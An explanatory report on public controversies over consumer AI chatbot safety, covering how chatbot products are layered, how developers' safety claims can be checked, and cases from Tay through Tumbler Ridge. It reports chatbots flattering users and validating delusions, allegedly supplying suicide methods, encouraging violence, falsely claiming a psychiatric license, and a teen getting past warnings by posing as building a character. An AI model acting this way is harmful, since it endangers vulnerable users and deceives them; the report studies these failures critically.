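# Public controversy over the safety of consumer AI chatbots and the claims their developers make

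## What is a consumer AI chatbot, and what counts as a safety claim about it?

A consumer AI chatbot is a computer program that converses with members of the public, in writing or aloud, through an app or a website. An early chatbot, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA from 1966, matched keywords in a typed sentence to replies he had prepared. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that a developer trains on huge amounts of text until they can produce fluent text. The familiar ones are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok, Meta AI and the role-playing service Character.AI. Each is a consumer chat platform, meaning that the company offers it directly to the public instead of only selling a model to other software makers.

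People use consumer AI chatbots for homework, recipes, company, and advice when they are struggling. In *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, Ortutay (2026) described alarm among parents, educators and child development experts, and critics who blame chatbots for harms ranging from cheating at school to suicide. The companies say their products are safe, or at least safer than before, and much of their evidence comes from tests that nobody else can run.

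ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users as of December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The number of people is probably somewhat lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers counted logins and browser cookies, so a person with two accounts could be counted twice. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), but monthly and weekly figures are hard to compare. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds have used an AI chatbot.

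### The layers of the product

ChatGPT is a software product made up of a trained network, called the model, and everything the company adds around it. A good deal of what users experience as the chatbot's character or caution comes from these additions.

The developer first trains the model on large amounts of text, then adjusts it toward the kind of answers the company wants. This second stage is called post-training. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's good, to post-training.

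The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the company places before the user's first message. Users do not normally see it in the chat. Anthropic publishes a version of the one for its Claude apps and, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, revises it periodically. According to daily.dev's summary, the April 2026 revision greatly expanded the section on child safety and added guidelines on disordered eating. A company can therefore change how its chatbot handles a vulnerable user by editing the system prompt, without retraining the model.

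Developers then add filters. Many are classifiers, smaller programs that score a message for, say, sexual content or signs of suicidal intent. They can scan both what the user types and what the model writes back, and a high score can block a reply or trigger another step.

One such step is routing. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that same month in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks. Two models may therefore write different replies in the same conversation.

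OpenAI added another layer in May 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about worrying things in a user's earlier chats. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time if a serious concern comes up later.

Age settings can affect all of these parts. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes it as "a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers, and interface features"; it is not a separate app or model. OpenAI switches it on when a user gives a teenage age or when a program estimates one from signals such as the age of the account, the hours of activity and the topics of conversation. The last part, the interface, is what users see, and it may add reminders to take a break or send an alert to a parent.

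### Why the same model behaves differently in the app and through the API

Outsiders can also use a model through an API, a programming interface that lets them send it text without going through the consumer product. Researchers like APIs because a script can run thousands of prompts overnight, but most of the layers just described are missing. For example, Anthropic's revisions to its app instructions do not apply to the API.

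Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts from nine standard tests to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the app, within seconds of each other. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was comparable to the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The researchers then tried to imitate the app by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to their API requests and by varying the settings an API user can control, but neither reliably closed the gap. They could not be certain they were comparing the same model each time, because companies do not generally reveal which version answers in the app.

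Answers to the same questions also differ more between the app and the API than within either one. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Repeated API answers scored 0.80 against one another and repeated app answers scored 0.86, but API answers scored 0.63 against app answers.

These are mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning. For the kinds of conversations that worry parents, the evidence is thinner and the differences are larger. Kirgis and colleagues had one AI model play a user sliding into conspiracy theories, mania or delusion, and ran 20-turn conversations from 14 openings. Research assistants graded every reply. ChatGPT-4o, an older version, showed nearly twice the intensity of bad behavior through the API as in the app, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5,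 the gap was much smaller and the app did worse. Fourteen conversations per condition is a small sample, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, though the main results held whichever grader the researchers used. If the direction of the error can change from one model to the next, testers cannot use a standard correction to predict the app's behavior from an API score.

### Why it changes from week to week

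The system behind a chatbot's name can change without any sign in its replies. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In "version drift", the company keeps the same model but changes how it delivers it, for instance the safety filters or default settings. In "product drift", the company replaces or withdraws the model behind the name.

Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and the balance of harmful and helpful behavior reversed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found smaller changes from day to day. It tracked the scores that chatbots gave to political questions, and every model's answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. Routing, model updates and new web search results are possible causes. But for several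 of the models, waiting 25 days changed the scores on presidential actions less than switching to a rival chatbot did.

Part of any difference between two tests is chance, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large changes on several tasks, but also found that a single version disagreed with itself 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked the same question again.

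A safety test therefore describes one version of a chatbot, accessed in one way, on one date. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions to ask any provider, including whether it discloses which API version its chatbot runs and whether it repeats and republishes its safety evaluation after an update.

### Five kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a public statement by a developer that its product avoids, reduces or guards against some harm. Developers make at least five kinds of safety claim, and evidence that refutes one kind may not refute another.

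An outcome claim is about what happens to users. At the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Ortutay that the company was making sure teenagers are "not exposed to material that they shouldn't be exposed to". Almost everyone would read this as a claim about how often exposure happens, though read literally it would be refuted by a single case. The measured rate would depend on whose definition of unsuitable material is used and on which real teenage conversations are sampled, and OpenAI holds those conversations. The company's written announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), is more guarded and speaks of safeguards "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful content. This wording describes what the safeguards are for, so it could be consistent with almost any number of transcripts in which teenagers received such content.

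A feature claim is a company's assertion that its product has a certain function. For example, according to the same announcement, parents who link their account to a teenager's can "receive safety notifications in limited high-risk situations". Outsiders can test this fairly directly by linking two accounts, typing something that should trigger an alert, and waiting for it. But unless the company publishes the conditions that "limited" refers to, it can explain any missing alert by saying that the situation did not qualify.

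Process claims concern how the company did its work. OpenAI wrote in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that it had "worked with more than 170 mental health experts" on an update to ChatGPT. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests.) Contracts, meeting records or the experts' testimony could show that claim false, but the chatbot's output could not. Even if the claim is true, that would not mean the product is safe, since a company can consult experts and ignore their advice.

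The same sentence of the addendum contains a measured claim, that the update cut responses falling short of OpenAI's "desired behavior" by 65-80%. Refuting it would require repeating the measurement on both versions, with the same or comparable prompts and the same written standard, and getting a materially different number. Even if the percentage is correct, readers need the starting failure rate to interpret it. An 80% cut could take the rate from 50% to 10%, or from 1% to 0.2%, and a parent would feel very differently about those two products. The figure also depends on OpenAI's own standard, so a critic who thinks that standard is too lax could accept the arithmetic but dispute how much the figure matters.

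Finally, a comparative claim ranks one model or version above another. When OpenAI defended its plan to route distressed users to reasoning models, it cited its own testing, in which those models "more consistently follow and apply safety guidelines". This would be false if the ordinary chat models did as well on the same prompts under the same conditions. Checking a comparative claim requires access to both models, which is a problem once a company retires the older one. The Youth AI Safety Institute could compare ChatGPT before and after the teen launch because it had already run its full set of prompts in the weeks beforehand. A model can also be safer than another without being safe. Kirgis and colleagues found that, in the app, ChatGPT-5 was clearly better than ChatGPT-4o but was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

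### Tests and verification

Most published numbers of this sort come from a self-reported test, one that the developer designs, runs, scores and publishes. For example, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% with its May 2026 update, based on its own evaluations of conversations meant to emulate high-risk situations. That figure may well be right, but OpenAI designed and scored the test itself.

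A test is independent if a party that the developer does not control designs it, runs it and publishes the result. Industry funding does not by itself disqualify a test, though readers may take it into account when judging the results. The Youth AI Safety Institute, for example, takes funding from industry, including makers of some products it rates. It discloses this and states that it keeps full editorial independence.

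Verification is narrower than either. It means checking a particular claim against evidence that the party making the claim does not control. If an outside group found bad answers to a quarter of its prompts, that result would not verify or refute OpenAI's 65-80% figure, because OpenAI measured a change between two versions, using different prompts and a different standard. To verify that figure, an outsider would need to run both versions or draw its own sample from production traffic, the real conversations people have with the deployed product. For now, independent evaluators have to take the few public reports on how people use chatbots at face value, as Kirgis and colleagues observe.

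### Why using the product does not settle it

Even a billion users may be poor testers of a chatbot's safety, partly because serious failures are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong. Someone who starts five conversations a day would have less than a 2% chance of encountering such a failure in a year. But 1.2 billion weekly users having one conversation each would encounter 12,000 every week.

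A record of conversations without failures is also weak evidence that a chatbot is safe. If failures occur at a rate *p*, the chance of *n* conversations without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and it takes roughly 3/*p* conversations to bring that chance below 5%. In the example, that is 300,000 conversations, or more than 160 years at five a day.

The calculation also assumes that failures are spread randomly among users, which is almost certainly false. OpenAI itself describes risks that, in a small minority of cases, become visible only late in a conversation or across several conversations. Someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets could go decades without seeing such a failure. A delusional exchange is a failure of this kind, but the user deep in it is among the people least able to judge it.

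The same chatbot can also behave differently from one account to another. Wang and colleagues turned off personalization and opened a fresh browser for each trial, but still could not rule out that companies were quietly testing different versions on different users. Parental alerts also vary by account. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. They received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of such conversations. Parents who test the feature themselves could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it works, depending on the account's history.

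## Which harmful outputs became public controversies, and how did they come to light?

Most people will never see a serious failure in their own chats, so the public has mostly learned about them from screenshots, news stories, leaks and lawsuits. The first famous case, Microsoft's Tay, was an exception because it posted publicly on Twitter. Microsoft built Tay to talk like a teenager and released it in March 2016. Users found that they could make it repeat whatever they typed, and within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, including some that users had not told it to repeat. Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours. Peter Lee, a vice president at the company, apologized and blamed a coordinated attack. He also wrote that Microsoft had run user studies and stress tests before the launch, so the gap between a company's tests and the public's experience dates back to at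 least 2016.

In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited group of people try a new chatbot in Bing, its search engine. Some of them posted screenshots in which it insulted or threatened users. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published the transcript of a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and capped them at five turns.

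The first widely reported death came a month later. A Belgian man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change, and the chatbot reportedly encouraged his idea of sacrificing himself in return for AI saving the planet. Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was adding helpful text beneath conversations on unsafe topics. The conversation became public only because the man's widow showed the logs to journalists.

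### Suicide and self-harm

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and most people heard of the case through press coverage of her suit. She alleged that her son had grown intensely attached to the chatbot and increasingly isolated, and that Character.AI had marketed a "dangerous and untested" product without adequate safeguards.

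The messages are the documented part. In the final exchange, the chatbot asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love". On its own, the line has nothing to do with death, but it reads very differently to someone who knows that he had earlier told the same character he was thinking about suicide. In one of those earlier exchanges, though, which the New York Times printed, the character told him not to talk that way and said it would not let him hurt himself. A reader who knows how the story ended can connect the two conversations, but the product apparently did not.

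Character.AI said that it was heartbroken and announced new protections, including a pop-up with a crisis referral, a message that directs users at risk to a helpline or other human help. In January 2026 it settled several families' suits, including Garcia's, on undisclosed terms, so neither side's reading of the messages will be tested at trial. According to Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), the company pointed at the time to the steps it had taken for teenagers, which include barring users under 18 from its chatbots.

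Adam Raine's parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone after he died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. They sued OpenAI in August and quoted the conversations at length in their complaint. By their account, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by November. They allege that it encouraged him to think positively until January, when it began giving him information about suicide methods. They also allege that it discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt and helped him draft a suicide note. They say that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

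OpenAI's first response was fairly contrite. In a post that August, it conceded that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, much as Microsoft had said about Bing two years earlier. Its answer in court that November was much more combative, calling the death devastating but denying responsibility. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and to trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had got around the warnings by claiming to be building a character. It added that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that his use of it broke the terms of service.

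The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. A chatbot can make a hundred crisis referrals and still undermine them with the answers it gives in between. The important evidence is the order of the messages and what ChatGPT wrote after each referral. The full transcripts would show both, but OpenAI filed them under seal, so the public has only the excerpts that the parents and the company each selected.

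### Delusion

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him. Within weeks the Wall Street Journal was able to report what ChatGPT had written to him, because he had posted videos of many of the conversations on YouTube and Instagram.

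In these conversations, ChatGPT assured him that he was not insane and put his risk of delusion at "near zero". When he said that his mother had tried to poison him through the air vents of his car, it said it believed him. He asked it to search a Chinese restaurant receipt for hidden messages, and it found symbols that it connected to his mother and a demon. These exchanges are about as well documented as anything in these controversies, but the public conversations include no discussion of killing his mother or himself.

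OpenAI said that it was deeply saddened and had contacted the police. Adams's estate sued in December, alleging that ChatGPT had accepted every one of his delusional ideas and built them into a universe with him at the center. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. The estate also alleges that the company refused to hand over the full chat history. If so, the public record of the chats consists of what a seriously ill man chose to film, and it may omit the most important days or weeks.

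Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He asked dozens of times whether it was real, and ChatGPT kept telling him that it was. He stopped believing it after he asked Gemini, which replied that the scenario was extremely unlikely. Brooks then gave his full transcript to the New York Times. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was investing in better model behavior with guidance from mental health experts. Brooks and Soelberg were both using GPT-4o. OpenAI had updated that model in April 2025 but withdrew the update within days because it made the model too flattering.

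Brooks's transcript is unusually good evidence because it shows how he went from an ordinary question about mathematics to a fixed belief, including every reassurance along the way. But it covers only one case, and someone who talked himself out of a similar belief after an hour would have had no reason to contact a newspaper.

### Sexual content and minors

Meta faced controversy in August 2025 over an internal guide that Reuters had obtained. The guide, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the Reuters findings carried in Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), it allowed a chatbot to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation, and one of its examples of an acceptable reply praised the body of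 a shirtless eight-year-old. It prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed Meta AI to write false medical information and to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. The word "erroneous" is hard to reconcile with the guide's list of approvers, which includes legal, public policy and engineering staff, among them Meta's chief ethicist.

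Meta's guide listed as acceptable some replies that the company later said it never should have allowed, though it included a caveat that the standards do not necessarily reflect ideal or even preferable outputs. The guide contains no real conversations with children, so readers cannot tell from it how many children received such replies. They also cannot check how Meta corrected the guide, because the company declined to provide the revised version.

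More of Meta's internal records came out in January 2026, through a lawsuit by Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, over sexual material and propositions that reached children on Facebook and Instagram. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* notes that the state obtained employees' emails and messages through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other its relevant documents. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the documents indicate that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff warned that the companions could have sexual interactions.

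Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* describes Zuckerberg as against "explicit" conversations with minors but also against parental controls, which one employee said staff had "pushed hard" for. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* includes Stone's reply that the state's portrayal was inaccurate and relied on selective information. He is probably right about the selection, since lawyers choose which emails to file. But to show that the portrayal is wrong, Meta would have to point to other emails that change it.

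Grok's scandal involved adults as well as children, and it happened in public because Grok posts the images it makes from its own account on X, Elon Musk's social network. On December 29, 2025, according to The Independent, X offered users a feature for altering real photos. People used it to undress strangers, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual positions. X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical limits on January 14.

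The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) quotes Musk as saying that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal", that adversarial prompts might occasionally produce something unexpected, and that the company fixes such bugs immediately. X said that Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. But Taylor Wessing cites reports that on the morning of January 15 people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear. The change reportedly covered the Grok account's public posts but not the Grok assistant inside X.

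Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5, gave it until January 9 to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on January 12 into whether X had failed to protect people in the UK from illegal content (Ofcom, 2026). It welcomed the later restrictions but kept the investigation open, and was still publishing updates on it in October.

Outsiders could count the images, unlike private chats, because they were on a public network. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the figure at 65%, or just over 3 million, but it also counted men and children. The group based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of about 4.6 million images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of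 sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis marked 12,995 of the sample as sexualized.

The sample is easily large enough to estimate the overall percentage. The estimate of 23,338 sexualized images of minors is less certain because it is based on only about 101 images in the sample. Chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction, and errors in judging age from a picture could add to that. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group also cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or the prompts, and had not determined consent. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show invented people, or users who altered photos of themselves, but a very large number would remain even if many were excluded for this reason.

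### Violence

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, was going through a divorce when he turned to Google's Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games, according to his family's lawyer. In March 2026 his father sued Google. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the allegations. Gavalas treated Gemini's synthetic voice as his wife. He became convinced that the AI was a conscious being and that someone was holding it captive in a warehouse close to the Miami airport. Gemini allegedly guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" there. In late September 2025, he went armed to intercept a truck that never appeared. He died by suicide a few days later.

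Google expressed its sympathies and said it was reviewing the claims. It said that the chatbot is "designed to not encourage" violence in the real world or propose that users hurt themselves, and that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. OpenAI used the same careful wording, "designed to", for its teen safeguards, and the wording is compatible with everything the father alleges. Google also conceded that "AI models are not perfect". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that this reply would suit someone who had received a bad recipe.

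The two sides largely agree about the referrals, and Edelson accepts that Gemini tried to send Gavalas to a helpline. He does not know whether Google's systems ever flagged the most alarming conversations to a human reviewer, because the messages on a user's account do not show what happened inside the company.

In the case behind British Columbia's lawsuit, the public knows a good deal about what happened inside OpenAI but has never seen what ChatGPT wrote. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI disclosed soon afterward that it had identified her account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". According to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, the company banned the account and considered telling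 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided against it because it saw no imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the shooting. Before the shooting, she had opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about.

The Wall Street Journal broke the story, citing people familiar with the matter. About a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police. Secondhand accounts of the Journal's report differ on who made the decision. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the employees themselves decided not to call, while heise online's *Rampage in Canada* reports that the employees discussed it and management decided.

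The victims' lawyers have built much of their case on the second version. In lawsuits filed in April, families alleged that a safety team had urged management to notify the authorities and that the company's leaders chose only to deactivate the account. Michigan Public (2026) reports that these lawsuits name GPT-4o. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes thirty more complaints from September, which allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the safety team's recommendation. One complaint makes the allegation against Lehane "on information and belief", the legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

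Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" to say Lehane had taken part in the original decision, and that public relations played no role. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already written to the town in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, but his apology does not establish who made that decision or why.

British Columbia announced its own suit in July and said on September 21 that it had filed it in California. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province had asked OpenAI for the chat records and the company had refused. The province alleges that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe" while its protections were inadequate and unenforced. OpenAI called the shooting an unspeakable tragedy and said it remained committed to working with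 governments and law enforcement.

No court has tested these allegations. The missing chats matter because they would show how ChatGPT responded. If it refused to discuss violence and urged her to get help, the case is mostly about when a company should call the police. If it played along or helped her plan, the product also failed, and the decision not to call the police looks worse because the reviewers had presumably read the replies.

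### False medical authority

Pennsylvania's Department of State, which oversees professional licenses, investigated a Character.AI chatbot named "Emilie" without waiting for someone to get hurt. The character's description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The state alleges that when an investigator opened a conversation and described feeling sad and empty, Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. The investigator asked whether it could judge if medication might help, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and a license to practice in Pennsylvania, and gave a fake license number.

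Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026. The state's announcement, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, describes the suit as the first of its kind announced by a governor and says the service has more than 20 million monthly users. The announcement does not identify an injured patient, and the state's legal theory does not require one, because the state considers falsely claiming to hold a license unlawful in itself.

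Character.AI would not comment on the litigation, but told NPR that its characters are fictional and made by users. It said that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer saying that the character is not a real person and that users should treat what it says as fiction. Further disclaimers, it said, warn against relying on characters for professional advice. This may all be true, and the investigator may have had such a disclaimer on the screen while Emilie was giving out its license number. A person who is unwell and wants to believe in the doctor has to decide whether to trust the disclaimer in the interface or the license number the model gave.

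The defense that users make the characters is only partly convincing. A user may well have written the line about a doctor of psychiatry, but it seems unlikely that one wrote the license number, which came up only in conversation. Character.AI supplied the model that produced the number.

### What each route lets the public see

Harmful outputs come to light fastest when chatbots post in public. Microsoft took Tay offline in less than a day, and Ofcom was questioning X within a week of the new Grok feature. Outsiders can also take a random sample of public posts to estimate how often harmful outputs occur. But most chatbot conversations are private, and the first evidence outsiders see is often a screenshot, which is quick to share and easy to crop. A screenshot of Bing making a threat, for example, would not show whether the user had provoked it earlier in the conversation.

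Family members who find a chat log can supply context that a screenshot lacks, but not every family can get to the log. The Raines could open their son's phone. A family without the passcode, or whose child deleted the chats, might never suspect a chatbot, and if they did, they would have to ask the company for the record. The deaths that reach the news are therefore a skewed sample, drawn from families who could get the messages and were willing to make them public.

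The lawsuits also came months after the deaths, about four in Adam Raine's case, five in the Gavalas case and eight in Setzer's. By the time Raine's parents sued, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. A company in that position can truthfully say that its product has changed, but nobody can tell from the old chat log whether the change helped.

Outsiders learn what a company knew mainly through leaks and legal discovery. Chat logs could not have revealed that Meta's chief ethicist was among those who approved the guidelines, or that OpenAI staff had argued over calling the police. But internal documents may have little to do with what the chatbot wrote, because a model may not follow its company's rules, whether they are terrible or excellent.

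Lawsuits can combine both kinds of evidence, and they have become the main way harmful outputs come to light. Bond counts more than 30 suits against AI companies over deaths and other harms to people before the September filings, most of them about ChatGPT. But a complaint presents only one side's case, and in the Raine litigation the company's detailed answer came three months after the accusation. Several of the best-known cases also share a lawyer. Edelson represents the Raines, Suzanne Adams's heirs, the Gavalas family and the Tumbler Ridge victims, and has shaped how the public first heard their allegations. This does not make any of the allegations false, but similarities between the complaints, such as a chatbot that isolates its user or a warning that the company ignored, are weaker evidence of a pattern than if unconnected lawyers had described them.

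An investigator's test avoids some of these problems. The state found Emilie without relying on a bereaved family or a leaker, and it could record the whole conversation from the first message. However, the investigator chose the character and the questions, so the test shows that a chatbot on the service could pose as a licensed psychiatrist, but not how often this happens to ordinary users.

Discovery in the lawsuits against OpenAI may still bring out some of the missing evidence, unless the cases settle first, as those against Character.AI did. The Raines have their son's messages but need OpenAI's internal records to show what the company did about the flags. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have an account of the company's internal debate but not the messages that staff were debating.

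## How common are these harms, and how much does the chatbot cause?

Lawsuits show that terrible conversations happen, but not how many. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the most widely cited figures. It estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

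These small percentages represent many people. Sam Altman said that month that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, calculated that the first two shares represented 1.2 million and about 560,000 people. ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users. The fourth column below shows how many people each share would represent today if the shares have stayed the same, though they may have changed.

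| Sign that OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one sign, so the rows overlap and can't be added up to get a total. The weekly shares also can't be converted into yearly ones. If the same 0.15% of users talked about suicide every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%, but if a different group did so each week, it would be nearly 8%.

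OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the estimates might change materially. Researchers have still relied on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, cites the attachment figure as evidence that some users are at risk of emotional dependence.

All three figures count people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal or psychotic for reasons unrelated to it. The 0.15% includes someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, gets a helpline number and calls it, as well as someone whose suicidal thoughts ChatGPT encourages. Allan Brooks, who believed for three weeks that his formula would change the world, might not have counted toward the 0.07%, because OpenAI treats an isolated delusion as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania. The count could also rise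 as the product improved, if people confided more in a chatbot that responded well.

To estimate harm, one would multiply the number of distressed users by the share who receive a bad reply and by the added chance that a bad reply leads to injury or death. OpenAI has estimated the first number. For the second, it has published percentage reductions and scores on deliberately difficult tests, but it warns that the error rates on those tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The third is missing. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, treats harms such as dependency as documented for some groups of users but not yet quantified as causal effects across a population.

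### Why rare conversations are hard to count

Even counts of conversations that show distress are unreliable, because these conversations are so rare. If 1 conversation in 10,000 shows a given kind of crisis, a million conversations contain 100 real cases. A detector that catches 99% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity) would find 99 of them. It would also flag 1% of the remaining 999,900 conversations, or 9,999. About 99% of its 10,098 flags would therefore be false.

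In general, if *p* is the share of conversations with a real crisis, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). With a specificity of 99.9%, about 91% of the flags would still be false. With a specificity of about 99.99%, half of them would be.

Counting every flag from the detector as a crisis would put the rate at 1% of conversations, a hundred times the true rate. Analysts can correct for this by subtracting the expected false alarms, but they need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it is 1% and they think it is 0.99%, their corrected estimate will be about 2 in 10,000, double the true rate. OpenAI makes a similar point in a footnote, using a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, but its post does not give the sensitivity or specificity of its own detectors.

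Real detectors can do much better than 99%. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, used a Gemini model to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Two of the researchers then read every message the model had flagged as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts. Twelve false alarms about suicide is very few for a collection of that size, but they made up 15% of the suicide flags. For violence, 38% of the flags were false alarms.

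These logs came from people in serious trouble. Real cases are presumably rarer in ordinary chatbot conversations, so a larger share of the same detector's flags would be false there. The researchers set a high threshold for these labels to limit false alarms, so the detector probably missed some real cases.

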